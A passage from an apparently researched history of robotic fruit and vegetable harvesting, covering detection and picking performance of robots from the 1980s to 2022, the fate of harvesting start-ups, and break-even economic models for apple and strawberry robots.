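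They also worked on automating the operator's part. *A vision system based on a laser range-finder*, by Jiménez, Ceres and Pons, describes software that searched laser images for spheres and calculated each fruit's position, radius and reflectivity. Searching by shape can in principle find fruit the same colour as the leaves, which Harrell's method could not do. The system had good detection rates and few false detections, but a laser, like a camera, cannot detect fruit hidden behind a branch.

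In Japan, Naoshi Kondo and his colleagues built robots for tomatoes, cucumbers and grapes. Their tomato robot judged depth with two cameras and had a seven-jointed arm. Six joints are enough to put a gripper at any position and angle within an arm's range. The seventh let the arm reach the same tomato in more than one posture, so it could avoid an obstacle. The three-jointed arms in France could approach a fruit from only one direction unless the whole machine moved.

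A Japanese apple-picking robot did well with fruit in plain view. Bulanon and Kataoka (2010), in *Fruit detection system and an end effector for robotic harvesting*, report that their system detected single apples with 100% accuracy, whether the light came from in front or behind, and measured distance to within 3 millimetres. The gripper pinched and turned the stem, detaching more than 90% of the apples in an average of 7.1 seconds. These results exclude fruit that the robot could not see.

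### Why the robots left a fifth of the fruit

None of the picking robots of the 1980s and 1990s harvested more than 75% to 80% of the fruit, according to UF/IFAS. Most of the unharvested fruit was inside the canopy, where leaves and limbs hid it from the camera or blocked the arm. Gripper failures accounted for some of the rest.

Hidden fruit limited how much of the crop a robot could pick. Whitney reports that robots in the Florida research could identify only about 75% of the oranges on a tree, and could not pick all of those because the tree's structure was in the way. If a robot sees 75% of the fruit and then succeeds with 95% at each of the four later steps in Vougioukas and colleagues' formula, it picks about 61% of the crop. Even with a perfect arm and gripper, it would pick only 75%. The robots that reached 80% must therefore have seen more of their fruit, perhaps because they worked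 on more open trees.

Reaching the fruit was a separate problem, and the line-of-sight design made it worse. With that design, the computer did not have to calculate distance, and no large limb stood between the camera and the part of the fruit it saw. But a gap between two branches that shows half an orange may be too narrow for a gripper as wide as the whole fruit. An arm with only one line of approach cannot pick that orange, while a human picker can move the branch or reach round it.

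Gripping failed partly because of earlier errors. A gripper that arrives off centre may close on a leaf or a neighbouring orange, and more than half of the oranges in the study that Tutle cites had a neighbour in the same zone. Detaching one orange can also set the others swinging, so the robot has to find them again.

Engineers could have tackled all of these problems by changing the tree. UF/IFAS notes that researchers had recognised by 1969 that tree design was critical to mechanical harvesting, and others developed the idea over the next three decades. Tutle also expected growers to hedge their trees to bring more fruit within reach. The tomato harvester had succeeded through changes to the plant. But the orange robots mostly had to work in groves planted for people with ladders, and a new grove takes years to bear a full crop.

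Federal money for mechanising the citrus harvest had also shrunk by the time Harrell began work in the 1980s, and the freezes of that decade further reduced interest in new machines. Most of the effort to automate American fruit and vegetable production went into handling and processing crops after harvest, according to NIMSS's *Integrated Systems Research and Development in Automation and Sensors for Sustainability*, a project description in a database of American agricultural research. It gives only a few examples of successful orchard machines, such as tree shakers and sprayers. When Florida's citrus industry resumed paying for field tests of harvesters in 1995, it chose two trunk shakers, a canopy shaker and a device that penetrated the canopy, but no picking robots.

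Lack of money can't be the whole explanation, because research continued in Europe and Japan and did not produce a robot that growers adopted either. In 2005, *A prototype of an orange picking robot* reported that an Italian group's machine took 8.7 seconds per orange, missing its benchmark of 6 seconds, and concluded that it could not yet replace human pickers. It was slower than Harrell's robot some fifteen years earlier, though it also handled the crates by itself.

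Cheap labour made it harder for picking robots to compete. Engineers in Florida had tried replacing ladders with mobile platforms, which mechanised the climbing but left people to find and pick the fruit. The platforms raised a picker's output by 30% to 40% at most, and they never proved worth the investment. A robot that missed a quarter of the crop had little chance of paying for itself when even these platforms could not. *A Review of Citrus Harvesting in Florida* (1995) concluded that 35 years of research had not produced a feasible machine to replace the state's 20,000 to 35,000 pickers. It added that engineers knew enough to mechanise a significant part of the harvest if labour became unavailable or too costly.

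Harrell's forecast has held up well. While Hans Moravec was writing *Mind Children* (1988), the book that gave Moravec's paradox its name, Harrell had already estimated the cost of automating one task of the kind the paradox describes. He had reason to be hopeful, since he was building the robot himself, but he still found that it would cost more than the people it was meant to replace. He also identified missed fruit as the problem to fix. Hands-on experience alone does not explain his accuracy, because CEMAGREF's engineers had also built a working robot, and their institute spoke of eliminating human pickers. The French claim was about what the idea might one day do, while Harrell had to enter a number for every cost, including the oranges left on the tree. But his estimate used Florida wages and machine prices from the 1980s, and it did not cover how long the robot would remain more expensive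 than human pickers.

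## Better fruit detection without comparable gains in picking, 2000 to 2022

The robots of the 1980s and 1990s missed much of their fruit because leaves and branches hid it from the camera, so engineers had good reason to work on vision, and they made a great deal of progress. After 2012 researchers could train neural networks on photographs to detect fruit in ordinary daylight, which earlier programs had done poorly. The robots' overall harvesting improved much less. Several of the best-documented machines of the period still left a third or more of the crop on the plant or dropped it on the ground.

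### Fifty robots compared

Bac, Van Henten and colleagues (2014), in *Harvesting Robots for High-value Crops*, compared 50 robots that engineers had built over three decades for fruit and vegetables that people mostly pick by hand. The averages were:

| Measure | What it covers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation success | Share of ripe fruit that the robot finds and locates | 85% |
| Detachment success | Share of located fruit that it harvests | 75% |
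| Harvest success | Share of all ripe fruit that it harvests | 66% |
| Fruit damage | Share of located fruit that it damages | 5% |
| Peduncle damage | Damage to the stalk that holds the fruit | 45% |
| Cycle time | Time per fruit | 33 seconds |

Harvest success and picking efficiency mean the same thing here. Performance had not improved over the three decades, and none of the 50 robots had reached the market.

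By these averages, robots lost more fruit after finding it than by overlooking it. Of every 100 ripe fruits, the average robot overlooked 15 and failed to harvest about 21 of the 85 it found. Perfect detachment would have raised its harvest to 85%, while perfect vision would have raised it to 75% at most, and probably less, because fruit that a camera overlooks also tends to be hard to reach.

The averages are only a rough guide because they combine machines that did different jobs under different conditions. A cucumber hanging from a wire in a greenhouse is a very different target from an orange inside a large tree. Many teams also made the task easier by removing leaves or fruit before the test. Not every team reported every measure, so each average covers a different set of robots.

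The average cycle time is the least informative figure because the times ranged from 1 second to 227. One robot that takes 227 seconds raises an average across fifty robots by about four seconds. The 1-second time, for a kiwifruit robot, may have been a design target. *Robotic Kiwifruit Harvesting using Machine Vision, Convolutional Neural Networks, and Robotic Arms* (Williams, Nejati and colleagues, 2017) mentions an earlier kiwifruit machine that was designed to pick four fruits a second but did not meet its targets.

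Average scores could have stayed flat while the robots improved, if researchers moved on to harder crops as the technology got better. The failure to sell any of the 50 is harder to explain away, although weak demand was part of the reason. *SWEEPER, the sweet pepper harvesting robot*, a project page from Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands, describes a cucumber robot the team had built more than 15 years earlier. Growers then had little need for automation, so there was no business case. But the robot was also slow. *A Survey of Robotic Harvesting Systems and Enabling Technologies* (Droukas, Doulgeri and colleagues, 2022) lists a cucumber robot, very probably the same one, with 80% success and a cycle time of 45 seconds.

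### From colour thresholds to learned detectors

Most early vision software relied on colour thresholds. An engineer chose a range of colours, and the program marked every pixel within that range, grouped neighbouring marked pixels into blobs, and kept the blobs of roughly the right size and shape. Harrell's orange picker used a statistical version of this method. Colour-based detection could work very well in steady light, and in 2011 one such program found 96% of the ripe tomatoes in a greenhouse. Results were worse outdoors, where the colour and shape detectors of the 1980s found about 75% of the fruit and a two-camera system tested on apples in 2000 recognised 65% to 70%.

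Thresholds are unreliable in an orchard. With kiwifruit, for example, the cameras look up at a canopy with the sun behind it, and the fruit vary in shape, hang at different angles and partly cover one another. Thresholds adjusted for one hour of the day can fail in the next.

A convolutional neural network learns from examples what to look for in a picture. It passes the picture through layers of small filters. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. People mark the fruit in a set of training pictures, and the training program adjusts the numbers in the filters until the network's output matches the marks. Researchers developed such networks in the 1990s. Interest revived in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues used one to classify images far more accurately than other methods in the ImageNet competition.

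Researchers usually score fruit detectors by F1, which combines the share of real fruit that the software finds with the share of its detections that are real fruit. A perfect detector scores 1. In 2016 the DeepFruits network scored over 0.9 on apples, avocados, mangoes and oranges. It took about 0.4 seconds per picture and also worked with new surroundings and camera positions. Later networks scored 0.83 on apples in orchards and 0.88 on kiwifruit.

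These numbers are not much higher than the 96% for greenhouse tomatoes, and a detection rate is a different measure from F1. The larger gain was that one method could handle a wider range of crops and conditions. An engineer no longer had to invent new rules for each fruit, and could instead retrain a network with a modest set of labelled pictures, such as the 63 that Williams and colleagues used.

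Detection scores, however, usually count only fruit that a person can see and mark in the picture, so a network can score close to 1 while much of the crop hangs behind leaves. To avoid this, Williams and colleagues photographed three patches of canopy, then picked and counted every kiwifruit in them. Of the 414 fruit, people could find 400 in the pictures and the network detected 316, which is 79% of the visible fruit and 76% of all the fruit. Matching the pictures from paired cameras then gave a position for all but one of the 316. The network did worst near the edges of the pictures, where the light was weaker.

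The robot's arms could reach only 231 of the 414 kiwifruit from where it stood. The vision system had located 207 of these, or 90%, and more training pictures might have let it find most of the other 24. Better vision would not have let the arms pick the 183 fruit that were out of reach, though some of those would have come within reach as the robot drove on.

### Peppers in a greenhouse

Sweet peppers are difficult for robots to harvest even in a greenhouse, because they grow close to the main stem among large leaves, often in clusters. A greenhouse should otherwise suit a robot better than an orchard, since the plants stand in straight rows, the machine can travel on the heating pipes, and no wind moves the fruit.

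Wageningen and its partners built their first pepper robot in a European project called CROPS. It had an arm with nine joints and detected ripe fruit as red blobs. *Sweet-Pepper Harvesting Robot* (Hemming, Bontsema and colleagues, 2014) describes its first test, done indoors on 194 peppers, some plastic and some real. The robot detected 97% of them, reached 86% and picked 79%. The test left out cutting the stalk because the gripper did not yet have a knife.

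The team then tested an updated version with two grippers in a commercial greenhouse in the summer of 2014. In the crop as the grower kept it, the robot harvested 6% of the ripe peppers with one gripper (three of 47) and 2% with the other (one of 43). After people removed the leaves that hid the fruit and thinned the clusters, the figures rose to 26% and 33%. Each pepper took 94 seconds, about 16 times the 6 seconds that the project had calculated to be economic.

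The detection software was part of the problem, since the team had fallen back on simple programs when its more advanced ones proved unstable. Over the same months the partners finished a better detector, which found every pepper in a set of test pictures with few false alarms. But in an earlier analysis, members of the team had found that a camera in one position could detect only 69% of the peppers and that detecting 97% took three positions, so recognizing peppers in pictures was not the main limit.

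The follow-up robot, SWEEPER, had a six-jointed industrial arm on a cart that drove itself along the rows. A camera in the end-effector recorded colour and distance, and a flash strong enough to overpower sunlight lit each picture. The robot cut the stalk with a fast-moving knife, caught the pepper in a set of fingers and put it in a container. SWEEPER found yellow peppers mainly by their colour. According to WUR, detecting green peppers among green leaves would need deep learning or special cameras.

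In *Development of a sweet pepper harvesting robot* (2020), Arad, Balendonck and colleagues tested the SWEEPER robot on 262 peppers over four weeks in a commercial greenhouse. The results below come from Wageningen University & Research (WUR) and from Hemming and colleagues.

| Robot | Commercial crop | Pruned crop | Time per pepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROPS, tested on double rows | 2% to 6% | 26% to 33% | 94 seconds |
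| SWEEPER, tested on double rows | 18% | 49% | 24 seconds |
| SWEEPER, estimated for single rows | 29% | 61% | 24 seconds |

Arad and colleagues summarise the trial as a harvest rate of 61% in the best conditions and 18% in current ones. Pruning the plants raised the rate from 18% to 49%. The other 12 points come from an estimate of how the robot would have performed if the plants had stood in single rows, as its designers had intended. In the usual double rows, many peppers hang on the far side of the plants, out of the arm's reach. WUR also uses the single-row estimates to compare SWEEPER with CROPS, although the earlier robot worked on double rows. A fairer comparison is 18% for SWEEPER against 6% for CROPS in the commercial crop, and 49% against 33% in the pruned one. That is still a large improvement, and SWEEPER was about four times as fast.

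SWEEPER rarely damaged the peppers it picked. WUR observed no harm from the drop into the container, and the cuts did not shorten the peppers' shelf life or raise the risk of infection. But Kleis wrote in Wageningen's magazine that a person picks a pepper in about six seconds and picks all of them. SWEEPER took 24 seconds per pepper, about half of which went to putting the pepper in the container (7.8 seconds) and moving the cart (4.7 seconds). In the laboratory, the team reduced the time to 15 seconds by running the arm faster. For its economic analysis, WUR assumed a robot that picked 95% of the peppers at 12 seconds each.

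HortiDaily's *Sweeper robot shows promising results* lists several failures that better detection would not have fixed. The fingers that caught the pepper were too stiff, and leaves or other fruit sometimes got in their way. The end-effector was bulky enough to collide with the plant. When the robot lost sight of a pepper or could not reach a position, it gave up instead of backing off and trying another way, as a person would. A variety with longer stalks was not easier to harvest, although the researchers had expected it to be. The knife sometimes slipped off the stalk, and because the software located only the body of the pepper, a longer stalk made it harder to guess where to cut.

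Harvey, an Australian pepper robot, had similar difficulties. It used deep learning and three-dimensional processing to locate both the fruit and its stalk. In a trial with 68 peppers, it harvested 76.5% in a pruned crop and 47% in an unpruned one, where clutter interfered with both the detector and the cutting tool. Each pepper took 36.9 seconds, excluding travel between plants. Harvey's success rate in the unpruned crop was well above SWEEPER's. Learned detection may have helped, but the two robots were tested in different greenhouses with different plants.

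### Apples and kiwifruit

Apple growers had already started planting fruiting walls. Silwal, Davidson and colleagues used this kind of canopy in *Design, integration, and field evaluation of a robotic apple harvester* (2017) and removed clustered fruit to make picking easier still. Their robot had an arm with seven joints and a hand that copied the way a person grips and turns an apple. It calculated each apple's position from a picture, then reached for the apple without correcting its aim on the way.

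The robot picked 127 of the 150 apples it tried for, or about 85%. It took an average of 1.5 seconds to locate an apple and 6.0 seconds to pick it. In *Mechanical Design and Field Evaluation of a Robotic Apple Harvester*, Davidson describes this as about three seconds faster than earlier apple robots, but adds that substantial obstacles to commercial use remained. The 85% rate counts only the apples the robot tried to pick, and it depended on people thinning the canopy beforehand.

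*Proof-of-concept of a robotic apple harvester* (Davidson, Silwal and colleagues, 2016) reports that the same group's system had already picked 95 of 100 apples from a replica tree indoors. Moving to a real orchard therefore tripled the failure rate, from 5% to 15%, even with the clusters gone.

The robot also damaged the skin of 6.3% of the apples it picked, and 26% came away with the spur, the short woody shoot that carries the buds for later crops. A grower would not notice the lost spurs in the bin but would have fewer apples the following year. Florida's Valencia growers had faced a similar loss when shakers brought down their young oranges.

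Engineers at Monash University in Australia tested an apple-picking robot on barely modified trees over the 2021 and 2022 seasons. *The Monash Apple Retrieving System* reports that the robot harvested 62.8% of the apples at 9.18 seconds each, with negligible damage. Under ideal visibility, it harvested 70.8% at 7.91 seconds each. This comparison is about as direct a measurement of the value of better vision as the period offers. Ideal visibility cut the failure rate by about a fifth, but the robot still failed to pick nearly three in ten apples.

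The kiwifruit robot that Williams and colleagues built in New Zealand lost much of the fruit after detaching it. Growers train kiwifruit vines over a pergola, so most of the fruit hangs below a flat canopy about 1.7 metres above the ground. The robot picked from underneath with four arms, each with three joints. Each hand closed soft silicone fingers around a kiwifruit, rotated it to snap it off its stem and let it roll down a chute.

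In trials in three orchards with 1,456 kiwifruit, the robot harvested 51.0%, left 24.5% on the vines and lost about a quarter. Most of the lost fruit fell after the hand had detached it, and the arms knocked down the rest while moving toward other fruit. About a third of the fruit that left the canopy never reached the bin. Ting's break-even standard for green kiwifruit allows a loss of at most 5%.

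Fixing one contact problem with the hands caused another. The team had fitted plastic skins over the silicone fingers so that the fingers would slide into a cluster without pulling on neighbouring kiwifruit. The skins also made the fingers too slippery to hold the target fruit, which caused most of the 138 failed grips in the first trial. After the team adjusted the skins, each later trial had 14 to 54 failed grips.

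The machine was also much slower than planned. The engineers had designed each arm to pick one fruit a second, or four a second for the whole machine. In the orchard the machine took 5.5 seconds per harvested fruit, 22 times as long as intended. Vision was the largest cause of delay. The network could process only small images, so the software cut each picture into 12 pieces and took 3 seconds to process them. Deep learning had made the fruit easier to detect in sunlight, but it also slowed the robot on the hardware of the time.

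Williams and colleagues expected that the machine could harvest 70% of the crop with further development. The later trial, with over 12,000 kiwifruit, used a new vision system and two new gripper designs. The time per fruit fell by about half, to 2.78 seconds, but the share of the crop harvested rose only from 51.0% to 55.8%. These two trials are a better test of progress than averages across crops because the same group ran both in the same country with the same aim.

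### Cutting lettuce in a field

Iceberg lettuce is easier to reach than fruit in a tree. The heads sit in rows on open ground, where a camera can look straight down on them. *A field‐tested robotic harvesting system for iceberg lettuce* (Birrell, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes Vegebot, a lettuce-cutting robot that a University of Cambridge team built with the British grower G's. One neural network located the lettuces, and another classified them as ready, immature or infected. A gripper then closed over the chosen head, and a blade driven by compressed air cut the stalk near the ground.

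The robot located 91% of the lettuces and harvested 88.2%, according to Tech Explorist, so it must have cut about 97% of those it located. That is far more than the 75% average for detachment in the 2014 review. But 38% of the harvested lettuces were damaged. The researchers, quoted in FreshPlaza, called this damage rate poor and said the robot needed more work to meet supermarket standards. If a supermarket rejected every damaged lettuce, only about 55% of the crop would be saleable. Each lettuce took the robot 31.7 seconds on average, compared with a couple of seconds for a person. The standard deviation was just as large as the average, so some lettuces took a minute or more.

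Birrell later explained on the website Artificial Human Companions that he had assumed the robot should calculate each lettuce's position in three dimensions and then move there. In the field, wind and bumps kept shifting the overhead camera, and he had to recalibrate the system after every jolt. He switched to visual servoing, the method Harrell had used for oranges, which was slower but much more reliable. He later trained a small neural network to make a fast first movement and used visual servoing only for the final approach.

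Cutting caused a series of mechanical problems. A lettuce stalk is dense, and of the three drive systems the team tried, only a straight push with compressed air cut it reliably. The first version had its drive cylinders close to the ground, where they caught on neighbouring lettuces. Raising them required a mechanism to transmit the force to the blade, and that mechanism kept breaking. A stainless steel version was strong enough but too heavy. Birrell notes that cutting and gripping needed almost no software, so better algorithms would have helped little with this part of the job.

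### What better vision left unsolved

A 2022 review of 47 fruit-harvesting robots from the previous two decades provides a rough check on whether these cases are typical. Only 28 of the robots had a published success rate, and only 13 had a published damage rate. Eight of those 13 damaged 10% or more of the fruit. The other five claimed 5% or less, but only one of them had extensive field data to support the claim, from 240 fruits. These figures look worse than the 2014 average of 5%, partly because the later review counted damaged stalks as well as damaged fruit. Teams that did not report damage may also have had more of it than teams that did, but this can't be determined from the published record.

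The same review found that only eight of the 47 developers claimed their robot worked in an unmodified environment. Many of the others had relied on plant supports, flat canopies or similar changes. Changing the crop in this way is sensible engineering, and it is how tomato harvesting succeeded. But a robot's score on a simplified crop applies only to growers who are willing to simplify theirs.

A detector that draws a box around a pepper locates the fruit, but to harvest it the robot must also find the stalk and the direction it runs. Stalks are thin, often as green as the leaves, and usually behind or above the fruit. Hemming and colleagues used the position of the plant's main stem to choose the angle of approach. With one of their grippers, the share of peppers grasped rose from 41% to 61% in the pruned crop, but only from 48% to 52% in the unpruned one. The tests covered 28 and 22 peppers,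 so the smaller gain may be chance.

A robot that grips the fruit and twists it off doesn't need to find the stalk. This is why twisting is common for apples, but it gives less control over where the stalk breaks. A 2008 apple robot caused no visible damage to the skin but pulled the stems out of about 30% of its apples. In the 2022 review, robots that twisted the fruit off averaged 75% success and those that cut the stalk averaged 65%. This is weak evidence that twisting works better, because engineers tend to choose cutting for soft fruit such as strawberries, which are harder to pick by any method.

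Fruits that touch in a cluster are hard to pick even when the camera shows each one clearly. A two-armed strawberry robot from 2019 picked every ripe strawberry that hung alone, but only 20% of those in the hardest arrangement, where a ripe one hung among unripe ones. Its gripper could push the neighbours aside, and another team tried blowing them aside with compressed air. Such methods succeeded 50% to 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when unripe fruit completely surrounded the ripe one. Better detection cannot help much here, because the robot has to move the surrounding fruit without damaging it.

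Most of the grippers in the 2022 review had no sensors. The robot moved the gripper into position and closed it in a fixed motion, without measuring whether it held the fruit, a branch or nothing. A person adjusts their grip continuously by touch. Engineers were working on soft fingers, suction and force control, and 28 of the 47 robots used soft or flexible parts, but holding a fruit well enough to detach it was still an unsolved problem in 2022. In *Design and Evaluation of End Effectors and an Indoor Simulated Orchard Environment* (2022), Dickinson lists it as one of the main technical issues for an otherwise promising vacuum-based apple robot.

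Developers mentioned slow operation more often than any other shortcoming, and faster vision could remove only part of the delay. If Silwal and colleagues' robot had located apples instantly, its time per apple would have dropped from 7.5 seconds to 6.0. SWEEPER spent half its time carrying peppers and moving its cart. Adding joints to an arm lets it reach round obstacles, but planning and movement take longer, so designers had to choose between speed and the share of the crop picked. One six-jointed apple robot took 6.5 seconds per fruit, while simpler arms that approached in a straight line took less than 2 seconds but skipped the apples they could not reach that way. Adding a second arm to the strawberry robot cut its time per fruit from 6.1 seconds to 4.6, whereas doubling its speed would have cut it to about 3.

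These weaknesses limit the value of any gain in detection, according to Vougioukas and colleagues' formula. Yet Droukas and colleagues found that most publications on the separate parts of a harvesting robot dealt with detecting and evaluating the crop. One likely reason is that detection is easier to test. A researcher can test a detector on stored photographs at any time of year, and other groups can use the same photographs to compare their results. Testing a gripper requires a robot and a ripe crop, and each fruit can be picked only once. Birrell points out that the field is unavailable for much of the year, and his team spent the winters on software.

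## Start-ups, costs and the break-even price of a harvester, 2016 to 2025

University groups built most of the picking robots of the 2000s and 2010s, and they could move on to other work once they had published their results. From 2016 several start-ups tried to turn robotic picking into a business, so they had to persuade growers that a machine would save them money. They raised tens of millions of dollars, but by the end of 2025 most of the best-known ones had closed or sold their technology to a larger company.

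### What became of the companies

Abundant Robotics was widely seen as the leader in robotic apple harvesting. It came out of the Californian research institute SRI International in 2016, raised $20 million in grants and venture capital, and built a machine that picked apples by vacuum. It shut down in June 2021. Its chief executive, Dan Steere, said it could not raise enough investment to launch a production machine (Courtney 2021, *Abundant Robotics closes shop*). The reason given in a liquidation memo was a lack of "market traction" during the pandemic (Crowe 2021, *Abundant Robotics shuts down fruit harvesting business*). Co-founder Curt Salisbury said the company ran out of money and had needed about $2 million more in revenue to keep its investors (Good Fruit Grower, *Abundant founder details successes and failure at hort show*).

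The three accounts fit together because investors wanted to see paying customers, even in 2021, a record year for venture capital. Wavemaker Labs, a company that develops start-ups, bought Abundant's patents and designs in October 2021 and relaunched the business as Abundant Robots in February 2022. None of the former staff had joined it by then, according to *Will core changes be enough for Abundant Robots?* (Crowe, 2022).

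Advanced Farm Technologies, of Davis, California, started with strawberries and moved on to apples. It raised $10 million and then $25 million, according to Farmmachinerysales' *TX strawberry harvester*, and the tractor maker CNH Industrial (2023) announced a minority stake in October 2023. In the spring of 2025 it laid off its staff and cancelled that year's apple harvest in Washington State. Its chief executive, Kyle Cobb, estimated that the company needed another $5 million to $10 million over two seasons to reach a commercial product. "The industry needs to know we were close," said Jeff Cleveringa, a grower on the state's tree fruit research commission, in Good Fruit Grower's *Citing funding shortfall, advanced.farm shuts down work on apple harvester*.

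Cleveringa and Cobb had both worked for the project's success, and the article gives no picking efficiency or damage rate to show how close it was. CNH did think the technology worth owning and bought the assets. Cobb said the start-up had met its technical milestone the previous season, according to FreshPlaza's *Robotic apple picking tech acquired to boost automation efforts*. Keith Veselka, another member of the commission, said growers could not rescue the start-up because the apple business was in a downturn, partly caused by labour costs. High wages make a robot more attractive, but they also leave growers with less money to buy one.

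Tortuga AgTech, founded in Colorado in 2016, got further than either. It had 150 robots and had spent $50 million over eight years when Oishii bought its main assets in 2025, according to AgFunderNews' *Oishii acquires Tortuga AgTech’s IP, assets, and engineering team*. Its chief executive, Eric Adamson, cited the fall in venture capital for farm technology. Oishii grows strawberries indoors in stacked layers, and FoodBev reports that it has added harvesting robots since the purchase. An indoor farm can adapt its plants, light and season to a robot more fully than an outdoor grower can.

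Indoor growers that later failed bought two other start-ups. AppHarvest, which grew tomatoes in large greenhouses in Kentucky, bought the robot maker Root AI in 2021 and filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Traptic was one of three companies that presented strawberry harvesters at a Californian field day in 2020, according to Fruit Growers News (2020). The vertical-farming company Bowery bought Traptic in 2022 and closed in 2024. These failures are weak evidence about whether the robots worked.

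Harvest CROO has lasted longest. Gary Wishnatzki, a Florida strawberry grower, started it in 2012 with the engineer Bob Pitzer, and other growers supplied much of the early money. Pitzer told Michigan Public (2018) that the robots found and picked more than half of the ripe berries, compared with 60% to 90% for a typical crew, and would be working commercially in another two years. Companies representing two-thirds of the strawberry industry were backing Harvest CROO.

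In 2025 Harvest CROO announced that its machine had matched human pickers in field trials. The Packer's *Harvest CROO touts commercially viable automated strawberry harvesting* reports the announcement but gives no speed, picking efficiency or damage rate. Late that year AgFunderNews' *DailyRobotics enters strawberry harvesting race* listed the company among strawberry-robot makers, most of which were still running trials.

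Nearly all the founders blamed funding. In *2025* (2026), its review of the year, the trade association Western Growers blames a poor fit between venture capital and farm robotics, which takes a long time to develop and earns slim margins. Those margins depend on what a working robot is worth to the grower.

### What an apple robot is worth

Economists have modeled robotic harvesting for apples and for strawberries. *Economic viability of robotic fruit harvesters to reduce large seasonal labor demands* (Charlton, Devadoss and colleagues, 2025) calculates the break-even price for apples, which is the most a grower can pay for a robot and still earn as much as with hand picking.

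The calculation starts from a 2019 budget for Gala apples in Washington, with a crop of 80 bins an acre. A bin holds 925 pounds, and a hand picker fills one in 1.5 hours at $18.79 an hour, including overhead. The robot has nine arms, each picking an apple every five seconds. It picks 60% of the crop, or 48 bins, and people pick the other 32. One operator, paid 40% more than a picker, looks after two robots.

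Of the hand-picked apples, 80% are good enough to sell fresh, at $481 a bin. For robot-picked apples the share is 75%. Processors take the rest at $64.75 a bin. The whole comparison can be worked out from these inputs:

| Per acre, per year | Hand picking | Robot plus hand crew | Effect on the grower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins sold fresh | 64.0 | 61.6 | |
| Bins sold for processing | 16.0 | 18.4 | |
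| Revenue | $31,820 | $30,821 | −$999 |
| Picking labour | $2,255 | $1,107 | +$1,148 |
| Packing charges | $18,360 | $17,972 | +$388 |
| Robot fuel and upkeep | none | $405 | −$405 |
| Overhead and interest on the costs saved | | | +$116 |
| Gain before paying for the robot | | | +$248 |

The exact gain is $248.42 an acre each year, which over a ten-year life at 5% interest is worth $1,952 an acre today. Charlton and colleagues assume that one robot covers 40.5 acres a year, which gives a break-even price of about $79,000. A grower who paid that much would take on the risk of a new machine and be no better off.

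The gain is a small difference between large sums, so it is sensitive to modest changes in the inputs. If wages rise by 25%, the robot saves about $316 more per acre, which more than doubles the original gain and raises the break-even price by 127% to about $180,000. Wages had passed that level by 2024, when Washington's legal minimum for foreign guest workers was $19.25 an hour, or about $24.06 with overhead, compared with $23.49 in the higher-wage case. However, the other prices in the model date from the 2019 budget, and apple growers' finances had worsened.

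The robot's assumed speed may be too high. In the model, each extra second per apple lowers the break-even price by about $38,000, because the machine burns more fuel and needs its operator for longer. The price reaches zero when each arm takes about seven seconds per apple, or a little over nine seconds at the higher wage. Zhu and colleagues' arms each took about 9.4 seconds per apple picked, and at that speed a nine-armed machine would be worth nothing to the grower at either wage.

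### Damaged and missed fruit

Damage affects the break-even price most. An apple bin that drops from the fresh market to the processor loses $416 in value, while picking a bin by hand costs about $28. The grower saves some packing charges on the rejected fruit, but one downgraded bin still cancels the labour savings on nearly eight others. Each extra percentage point of damage lowers the break-even price by about $36,000.

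The baseline robot modelled by Charlton and colleagues spoils five percentage points more of its fruit than human pickers do. Its break-even price would be about $224,000 if the difference were one point, and below zero if it were 7.5 points. Zhu and colleagues' robot punctured 5.5 to 12.5 percentage points more of its apples than hand pickers did. If a packing house rejected every punctured apple, a difference that large would make the modelled robot worth little or nothing.

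The result is worse for Honeycrisp, a variety that sells for more and bruises more easily. The baseline robot would leave a Honeycrisp grower $353 an acre worse off each year, even if it were free. A price of $150,000 would be justified only if the share of apples the robot spoiled were at most 1.7 percentage points higher than the share people spoil.

Missed fruit looks much less serious than damage in this model. Raising the robot's share of the crop from 60% to 80% adds only $34,000 to the break-even price, slightly less than cutting damage by one percentage point does. The effect is small because the model assumes that the follow-up crew picks everything the robot leaves, at the same 1.5 hours a bin as in a full orchard.

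That favors the robot, because the apples it leaves are the slowest to pick. If those bins took the crew just 25% longer to fill, the extra wages would cancel the $248. Without a follow-up crew, the grower would be about $2,860 an acre worse off than with hand picking, before paying for the machine. This is consistent with Harrell's cost analysis for oranges.

These figures also help explain why Abundant struggled to find customers. After five years its prototype took 66 minutes to fill a bin, against a target of 50. A hand picker in the model takes 90 minutes, so the machine did the work of about 1.4 people. In a 900-hour season it would fill roughly 820 bins. Picking those by hand would cost about $23,000, roughly the same as one full-time attendant at the model's operator wage. Abundant was aiming for $10 a bin, about a third of the cost of hand picking, but its prototype replaced too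 little labour to come near that.

### The strawberry case

Strawberries should suit a robot better because picking makes up so much of their cost. California's growers pay more than $35,000 an acre each year in picking wages, about 40% of their total costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California’s strawberry fields may not be forever. Could robots help?* (2022). Delbridge, who wrote the standard economic analysis, *Robotic strawberry harvest is promising but will need improved technology* (2021), interviewed executives at the robot makers Harvest CROO and Agrobot in 2019.

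Delbridge assumed a $500,000 machine with 16 arms and a ten-year life. It works in a 50-acre field alongside ordinary crews, who pick the acres it cannot get to when the fruit is most plentiful. He then varied the speed, the share of ripe berries the robot picks and the piece rate, meaning what a worker earns for each tray. At a piece rate of $1.90, hand picking earned the grower $3,992 an acre. With each robot arm picking a berry every 10 seconds, the results were:

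| Share of berries the robot picks | Robot alone | Robot, then crew at 1.5 times the piece rate | Robot, then crew at twice the piece rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$9,391 | −$3,341 | −$5,703 |
| 70% | −$3,466 | $164 | −$1,253 |
| 90% | $2,053 | $3,263 | $2,790 |

Hand picking does better in every case. Delbridge treats the follow-up crew more realistically than Charlton and colleagues do, because he expected workers to demand more per tray for picking over a thinned field. His figures imply a sale price of about $10 a tray, far more than the wages saved by leaving a tray unpicked, so it is usually better to pay a crew extra to go back for the berries.

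When Delbridge varied the robot's speed at the same piece rate, the robot beat hand picking only when it took seven seconds per berry and picked 90% of the crop. At that speed, a robot picking 70% overtook hand crews only when the piece rate reached $2.50. Both methods were then losing nearly $2,000 an acre, because his model holds the price of strawberries constant. A wage rise that makes the robot the better choice can therefore make the whole crop unprofitable, unless shoppers pay more.

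Delbridge thought that 10 seconds per berry and a 70% to 80% share were reasonable goals and could make robots financially attractive in some form. In his tables, however, a robot working at 10 seconds and 80% beat hand picking only at the highest piece rate he tried, $2.70, and at that rate each method lost between $3,800 and $4,000 an acre.

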